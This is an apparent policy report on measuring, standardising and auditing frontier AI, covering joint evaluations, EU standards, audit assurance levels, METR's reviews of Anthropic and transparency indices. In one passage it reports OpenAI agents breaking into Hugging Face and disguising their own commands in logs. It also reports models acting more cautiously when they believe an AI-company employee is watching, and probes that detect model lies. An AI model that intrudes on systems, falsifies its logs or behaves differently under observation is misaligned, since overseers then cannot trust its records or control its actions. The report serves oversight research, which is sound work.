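By sharing code and logs, the institutes traced the gap in mathematics to two settings: how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and how long that text could be. Singapore and the US had even used the same worked examples in their prompts.

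The network called the corrected results aligned, but the UK and US scores still differ by 1.6 points. Their margins are about one standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, so the gap is about twice the combined error. Both institutes also used the same questions, which means that luck in choosing them affected both scores similarly and explains little of the gap, and that some difference in method probably remained.

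In the reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The standard deviation of the three institutes' scores was 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins they stated. If nobody specifies the prompt, a reader should treat such a score as uncertain by roughly nine points either way, though three institutes are too few to estimate this well.

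*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. An AI judge and human annotators both marked the answers, and their marks differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu answers, and more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages. Most often, they differed because a model gave a warning followed by harmful content and the judge accepted the answer. Safety scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of the English scores, so a judge this lenient could hide much of the difference between languages.

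Some disagreements came from differences between countries' laws. One prompt was meant to get the models to violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian annotators marked the Cantonese answers, and the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so complying with the prompt was not a violation there.

The third exercise, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two AI agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. They often disagreed about whether the task itself was malicious, or whether an agent that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question had behaved safely. The annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about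 whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up by jointly evaluating how agents leak data during routine work.

The exercise's report also shows why reporting formats matter. The Canadian chapter gives one agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French chapter gives 60%. Neither chapter explains the difference, but if 89 tasks passed, it could come from the French chapter excluding eight unscorable tasks from the total of 156.

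In a separate part of the exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on 119 hacking puzzles. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance. Seah and colleagues identify that model as Model E in their results but as Model F in their summary. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do.

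Only the pilot came close to a proper comparison round. In the language exercises, Singapore ran most of the tests and the other institutes mainly graded answers, although Japan and Australia repeated some of the runs in the second exercise. This was an efficient way to study graders, but it can't show whether ten institutes working separately would get the same result. The network could find out by having every member test the same open model once a year.

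### What existed at the end of 2026

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first shared guidance, addresses the problem the pilot exposed. It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but lets them vary how they obtain the answers. Someone comparing prompts should keep the other settings fixed, while someone testing the limit of a model's ability may need a different prompt for each model. The guidance mostly concerns tests of capability and leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, behavioural tendencies and the interpretation of results, so the institutes have yet to agree on how to measure much of what a long-term series of safety measurements would track. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for further guidance.

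The network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2. NIST invited comments on the first public draft until March 31, 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the network was still citing that draft in July. In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST proposes statistical models that often estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely, and demonstrates them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. NIST has also started testing AI models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

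Europe's committee, JTC 21, has concentrated on management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the first standard written to support the AI Act. The standard covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it was adopted on July 12, 2026 and has legal effect from October 14. The standard gives companies that follow it a clearer way to show that they meet Article 17 of the Act, but it does not establish how often a hiring system wrongly rejects people. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. One of the published documents sets competence requirements for professional AI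 ethicists.

### Late standards and the postponed duties

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission had originally asked for the supporting standards by April 2025. When it became clear they would be very late, CEN and CENELEC agreed on an emergency procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft approved at the enquiry stage could skip the formal vote, and that the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

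This was not enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys. It took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. Its preamble cites delayed standards, missing guidance and the late creation of national authorities as reasons. Companies could legally have complied without the standards, but each would have had to work out its own way of proving compliance. Even EN 18286, the first standard to be ready, gained legal effect ten weeks after the original deadline.

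The delay also affects measurement, because one of the postponed duties is to build high-risk systems so that they automatically log events. Records from systems that don't do this yet may start 16 months or more later than planned.

The Commission had first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This was the better choice, because under the Commission's proposal a company that wanted the rules delayed would have had a reason to slow down the standards committee. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the Commission to request further standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together.

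### A detailed method or a replaceable annex

A measurement standard that specified everything down to the exact prompts would make it easier for laboratories to agree, but it would soon be out of date. Suppose a committee picks a new test that stays useful for five years, as MMLU did, and takes three years to write the standard. The standard would be useful for two years after publication, then outdated for three more until its scheduled review. Developers could also train on the published prompts.

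A standard could instead contain only a general requirement, such as measuring how often a system gives material help towards serious harm. Such a standard would stay relevant for decades, but each developer could pick a test that suited it, and nobody could compare the results.

A standard avoids most of both problems if it keeps the requirement stable and puts the test in a replaceable annex. The main text would define the property, the precision needed, how to state uncertainty and how to change tests. The annex would identify the current test, which a small group could replace every year or two. The main text should probably also include worked examples of borderline cases, because many disagreements in the joint exercises were about what counts as harm, and those judgements probably change more slowly than the tasks do.

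Replacing the annex can change how strict the standard is without anyone voting on it. Suppose the limit is 5% and a system gives harmful help in 4% of cases on the old test but 7% on a harder new one. The system now fails although it hasn't changed. To keep the standard equally strict, the committee can shift the limit by the same amount as the system's score, using the log-odds scale of item response theory:

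$$\ln\frac{0.07}{0.93}-\ln\frac{0.04}{0.96}\approx 0.59$$

Adding 0.59 to the log-odds of 5% gives a new limit of about 8.7%. The committee should base this adjustment on several systems, since one may be unusual. It could still decide to tighten the limit, but it would have to do so openly.

The EU faced a similar conversion in 2017, when it introduced a new laboratory test for cars and used results from both the old and new tests to translate its carbon dioxide targets. In 2018 the Commission found signs that carmakers were declaring inflated emissions on the new test, which would have given them looser targets later. AI developers would have the same incentive to do badly on a new test while a committee was using their results to set the limit.

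A replaceable annex is also hard to reconcile with EU law, because the Official Journal refers to a particular edition of a standard. EN 18286 took legal effect 94 days after its adoption, so an annex that changed every year could be without legal force for a quarter of the time. The standard could instead require whatever test a named public institute currently publishes. That would be faster, but it would give the institute a great deal of power, so the main text would need to limit what the institute may change.

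### Who sits on the committees

Critics of AI standards argue that the companies with the most at stake dominate the committees that write them. Taking part is expensive. If following one draft takes a day a week, following all 35 that JTC 21 has in development would take seven full-time experts, which a large AI company can afford and a patients' charity can't. Companies that dominate a committee could favour tests that their systems already pass, or paperwork that smaller competitors can't afford.

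A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, raised concerns about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27. The emergency procedure makes the concern more serious, because an objection that fails to stop a draft at the enquiry has to wait for the next edition. CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the procedure is exceptional and temporary.

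EU law offers some protection. Standards bodies must encourage consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses to take part, and the EU helps fund organisations that represent them. The Commission reviews each standard before giving it legal effect, and can write common specifications itself if the committees don't produce a suitable standard. However, the Commission checks whether a standard matches the law, and a standard that does can still contain a poor test.

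Companies also know their systems better than anyone else, so a committee without them might write tests that nobody could run. They do not always resist being measured. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) urged Congress to give NIST $15 million more for AI measurement and standards. It argued that better measurement would support regulation and create a market for certification. A company that expected to do well in certification would have an interest in such a market. Governments have interests too, and NIST (2026) announced that its AI centre would continue to advocate for US interests during the international network's discussions.

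Standards bodies could make any dominance easier to see by publishing who attended each meeting, who paid the attendees and how each country voted. If outsiders suspect that a committee chose a test because it suits certain companies, an independent institute can run that test and a rival one on the same models and publish both sets of scores.

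## Building audit bodies whose findings stay reliable

A company can claim to follow a measurement standard without doing so. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, in which the auditor sees information that the public does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and products. When developers share more, they usually negotiate each contract separately and keep its terms private.

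The more independent auditors are of a company, the less access they tend to have to its systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives a classification in which a company's own teams can inspect everything, while outside researchers typically see only a system's inputs and outputs. Contracted auditors and regulators fall somewhere between the two.

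### From scope to published opinion

Suppose a developer tells its customers that staff test every new model version for dangerous capabilities before release. Under the process that Brundage and colleagues propose, an audit of this claim would go roughly as follows:

1. A contract fixes the scope, the objectives and the auditor's responsibilities.
2. The auditor writes down the questions, the metrics and what would count as success, before seeing any results.
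3. The company opens its systems and records and makes staff available for interviews.
4. The auditor gathers evidence, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the tested version is the one customers use.
5. The company reads the draft and may correct factual errors. The auditor records its objections and how the final text deals with them.
6. The auditor issues an opinion that states the scope, any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. The company's board receives the full text, and the public may receive a shortened or redacted one.

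Writing down the criteria first prevents disputes like the one over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The developer replied that its scores were equally accurate for each group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has defined "fair".

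An audit's scope can also mislead readers. An auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot is safe while a more dangerous internal model runs with fewer controls. The company might change a filter the week after the audit, or protect its public product well but its model weights badly. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion about the whole company from one part of it. They want auditors to examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making.

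An auditor can rarely check everything. Suppose a developer has released 200 versions, and the auditor examines the records of 30 chosen at random. If staff skipped the tests for 20 of the 200, the auditor has a 97% chance of finding at least one case. If they skipped the tests for only four, the chance drops to 48%. Finding no skipped tests in the sample is therefore good evidence that staff don't skip them often, but only weak evidence that they never do. The few versions that went untested may be the rushed releases that matter most.

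### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know how hard an auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with very uncertain cost estimates:

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
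| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
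| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies largely on what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies and could gain from a market in audits, but they are frank about what a lower-level audit can't show.

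Anyone comparing audits from different years needs to know how thorough each audit was, as well as what it found. Suppose a limited audit uncovers 30% of a company's safety problems and a moderate one uncovers 60%. A limited audit of a company with 20 problems finds six. Two years later, the company has reduced its problems to 15, but a moderate audit finds nine, so the published count has risen by half even though the company has improved.

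### Opinions that expire

An audit opinion that is correct when published can be wrong a month later. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose matching the timing of reviews to how quickly each part of a company changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as settings and the behaviour of the public product.

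Each opinion would also list the assumptions it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If any of these changed, the opinion would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if its activities change and no longer meet the requirements.

If an audit opinion covers only the exact version tested, AI companies could be without a valid opinion most of the time. If major updates arrive at random at the rate of GPT-4o's, about five a year, such an opinion has only an 8% chance of still being valid after six months. A looser rule would ignore small changes, but nobody has agreed on how large a change should require a new review, and developers would have an interest in calling their changes small. The auditor could instead rerun a short, secret set of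 tests after every update and let the opinion lapse if the results moved by more than an amount fixed in advance. Lapsed opinions should stay on the public record with their dates so that later readers don't see only the ones that survived.

### What access, data and computing power each buy

Developers resist giving auditors access to the inside of their models, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested how much that access helps auditors, and whether more data or computing power could make up for not having it.

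Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits, training a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor in each. In the first, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, measured as the gap between its average predictions for each group. In the second, the probe had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different query, chosen to give the opposite result while looking plausible. In the third, the probe classified whether a large language model's reply was a lie. They trained 1,650 small classifiers for the first audit and 1,500 for the second, and used four openly available language models for the third.

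In each audit they varied access, data and computing power. Access ranged from the model's final answer, to its numerical confidence, to its hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. Data was measured by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the size of the probe. They scored the two detection tasks by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

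| Audit task | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between groups | Reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Spotting swapped answers | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped beyond the smallest probes |
| Spotting lies | First hidden layer added 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less each | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 |

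An auditor can measure the gap between groups from outside by asking the model enough questions, because the gap is a property of its answers. But a probe given only final answers did no better than chance at detecting swapped answers, however many queries it made, because a bare yes or no doesn't show which query produced it. An auditor who suspects this kind of cheating needs access to the model's internals.

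For lies, more data only partly made up for less access. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. A company might therefore reasonably offer an auditor one layer instead of all of them, though this would depend on the model. In Mistral's model, deeper layers kept providing more information, and extra data could make up for missing access.

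The lie detectors also generalised badly. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive, but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't otherwise give, the probes for two models did no better than chance. Extra training data often made this worse. An audit body that validates a lie detector in 2027 can't assume it will work on the models of 2032, and should test it on fresh examples in every wave.

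These results are too preliminary to serve as rules for auditors. The classifiers had five inputs, the lies came from a benchmark, and the published contour charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on the test data, which overstates how well the probes perform. Other methods might also achieve more with the same resources. Still, the differences between tasks are large enough to count against any law that grants all auditors one fixed type of access.

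### The pollution audits of Gujarat

None of these resources help if the auditor has a reason not to find anything. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many factories to have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement for two years, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

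They divided 473 factories at random. In the control group of 240, the old system continued. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
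- In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements earned more.

At the control factories, which stayed under the old system, auditors reported that 7% broke the limit for particulates, a major air pollutant. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

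In a survey after the experiment, factories under the new system also polluted less than the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fund or the repeat measurements. It does show that a series of measurements from auditors' reports can be badly wrong even when it looks complete and consistent. An analyst with ten years of the old reports would have concluded that nearly every factory in Gujarat met the standard.

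### Arthur Andersen and the inspection of auditors

The risk of losing its reputation and clients is not enough to keep an audit firm honest, though firms often argue that it is. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, faced that risk and still approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and collapsed. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the collapse as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor.

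The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects completed audits and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. It inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and the others at least every three years. A levy on public companies provides most of its funding. The Act also bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and requires the lead partners on an audit to rotate off it after five years.

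Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although independent directors now have to make the choice. The board's inspectors still find serious faults. In about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. Nobody would have these figures without inspections, but they overstate the problem among audits in general because inspectors pick many audits that look risky.

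Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that would set standards subject to government approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006 does not fill this role because it covers bodies that certify management systems.

### Six clients and a handful of auditors

Only a few companies build frontier AI, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and the PCAOB oversees the auditors of thousands of companies. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. An AI auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would earn about 17% of its income from each. If it worked for only two of them, it would have to earn 80% of its income elsewhere to keep each one's share at 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher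 threshold.

Punishing an auditor is also harder in a small market. When Andersen failed, four large firms remained to take over its clients. If an AI oversight body shut down one of three qualified auditors, some developers might be left without an auditor, and everyone involved would know this in advance.

Central payment would work well for AI audits. Six yearly audits at AAL-2 would cost at least about $6 million, which the developers could pay into a common fund run by a third party. Brundage and colleagues recommend moving away from direct payment before the industry gets much bigger. Random assignment works less well because there are so few auditors, and some of their staff have worked for the developers or own shares in them. But even a draw between two eligible firms prevents a developer from choosing the friendlier one.

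Repeat checks may be the most useful part of the Gujarat design. Suppose an auditor reports 50 test results and shades five of them in the client's favour. A second team that repeats ten of the 50, chosen at random, has a 69% chance of including at least one shaded result, and a 97% chance over three such yearly audits. Repeat checks work for test scores and for records of who approved a release. They work less well for a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", because two honest teams could disagree and no measurement can show which is right.

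### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon series, has done more of this work than most. It takes no payment from the companies for its assessments but accepts free use of their models. In May 2026, it published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk from AI systems that automate AI research (METR, 2026). The review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

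Two further reviews followed in the autumn, on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

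METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and their combined time equaled that of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

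Much of the evidence for this estimate is secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic had a threshold near it. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares what the company wrote for different readers. In its public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's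 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

METR's access led to a correction that no outsider could have made. But the result isn't an independent finding that the public can rely on, because readers can't examine most of the best evidence. METR and Anthropic could partly fix this by agreeing now to seal the unredacted text until 2032, when secrets that would help a competitor in 2026 will be worth little.

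The changing terms also make the reviews hard to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a better model for a series because it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. If METR repeated it every year on the same contractual terms, readers could start to compare results across years.

### Six days at OpenAI

An audit after an accident is harder to plan. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The three had to answer seven agreed questions, mostly about July 7 to 13. The terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the later compromise of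 its infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked in the text. The investigators also could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues point out.

OpenAI had planned to host the team for two days, then invited it back twice, for six days in total. The extra visits improved the findings. The investigators first thought a word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI also gave them a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

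Even so, the team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to get through, and it left much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also false, because the agents under investigation had disguised some of their own commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. Auditors of AI agents can't assume a log is accurate if the agent they are investigating could write to it.

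METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next accident. It wrote that this concern had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's separate 37-page report covered the events before and after the attack. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so the public still depends on OpenAI's account of those events.

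### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that frontier developers should give outside evaluators a permanent place in their companies, with access like an employee's. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable.

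The argument for this is that auditors need more than documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The second and third visits to OpenAI support his view.

Chiodo nevertheless considers the proposal naive, because auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, also expects cultural capture and thinks that companies will redact for political and commercial reasons. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have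 strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work from the same shared centre as METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

Giving evaluators employee-like access could distort their measurements. Researchers at the AI laboratory Transluce found that models gave slightly more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, when they believed they were talking to an employee of an AI company. An embedded evaluator who tested a model only through a staff account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

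Gyges is right about authority, but METR hasn't acted like a captured auditor, since it contradicted Anthropic on the threshold and criticised the company's evidence on misalignment. We can't tell from that record how METR would behave if an honest finding might end its access. It is worth having embedded evaluators collect evidence, provided that someone else signs the audit opinion. A separate team, paid from a common fund and never based at the company, could repeat a random sample of the embedded team's work. Members of the embedded team could rotate every few years, and a law could stop the company from removing them early.

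### Audit duties from December 2026 to 2028

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI with the White House in September 2026. The dates came in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
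| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board, which would check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The companies' promise sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could keep it by signing a contract on December 31 for an audit of any depth. Even an AAL-1 audit typically takes several weeks, so the board committees may well meet before the auditors have anything to report. If the companies published the scope, assurance level and expected completion date of each contract, outsiders could at least tell a serious audit from a token one.

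An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. California has passed two laws on AI auditors. One starts work on standards for them, and the other creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition.

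A long series of audits needs a yearly legal requirement, so that a developer can't skip a bad year. That requirement will also create demand for more auditors than now exist. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, and such people can earn far more by building the models. If Illinois's first audits are shallow because auditors are short of staff, and later ones go deeper, the number of reported problems will rise in the early 2030s even if the developers are getting safer.

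## Publishing results in a form that lasts

Audits and measurements help the public only if someone publishes the results in a form that readers can compare with last year's. Disclosure means publishing information about an AI system, its developer or its harms, whether or not a law requires it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have run since 2023, is one of the few attempts to track disclosure over time. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, such as the language models behind chatbots.) The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Much of the rise and the later fall came from changes in how the researchers gathered information and which companies they scored, rather than from changes in how open companies were.

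### One hundred questions about each company

The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about its flagship model, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. Upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, and one is whether the company discloses how much energy the final training run used. Model indicators cover the model's properties, abilities, risks and safeguards. Downstream indicators cover how people use the model and what the company does about misuse, and one is whether the company publishes statistics on how it enforces its usage policy.

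For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies then saw their scores and could contest them or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

A company can earn a high score by publishing a lot, even if its products are unsafe, since alarming test results earn the same point as reassuring ones. The standard for a point has also changed. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) call their scoring generous and say they usually rounded half-points up. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point by listing "text generation" as a capability of its language model, and had to list the capabilities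 it had specifically trained for.

### Why the average rose and fell

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for seven, researchers for six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average of the six companies present every year | 36 | 54 | 43 |

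In 2024 the researchers kept the indicators but asked companies to submit reports, instead of searching for public information. Companies disclosed facts in these reports that they had never published, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without them the 2024 average would have been about 44, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The public did learn more from the reports, such as that Writer, which builds AI for businesses, had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days. But companies released these facts because the researchers asked, so the disclosures are weak evidence that companies had become more open in general. OpenAI made only one new disclosure, about detecting machine-generated content, and its score rose by one point.

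Some of the remaining 7 points may reflect information that was public in 2023 but that the researchers missed. In 2025 they had an AI agent search for information about six companies alongside the human team. The agent found material the team had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per company, while the team found material the agent had missed for 8.

The 2025 fall is even harder to read as a change in conduct. The overall average dropped by 17 points, but the average for the nine companies in both editions dropped by only 6, from 55 to 49. The rest of the fall came from changes to the list of companies, as five developers that had averaged 63 left the index and four that averaged 22 joined it (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by less than 2 points, from 56 to 54, even though several indicators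 had become stricter.

Individual companies' scores changed far more than that steady average. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14. All four faced the same new indicators, so a general increase in difficulty can't explain why some scores rose and others fell. Skill at filling in the form may explain some of the difference, since almost every IBM answer follows the format of the researchers' examples.

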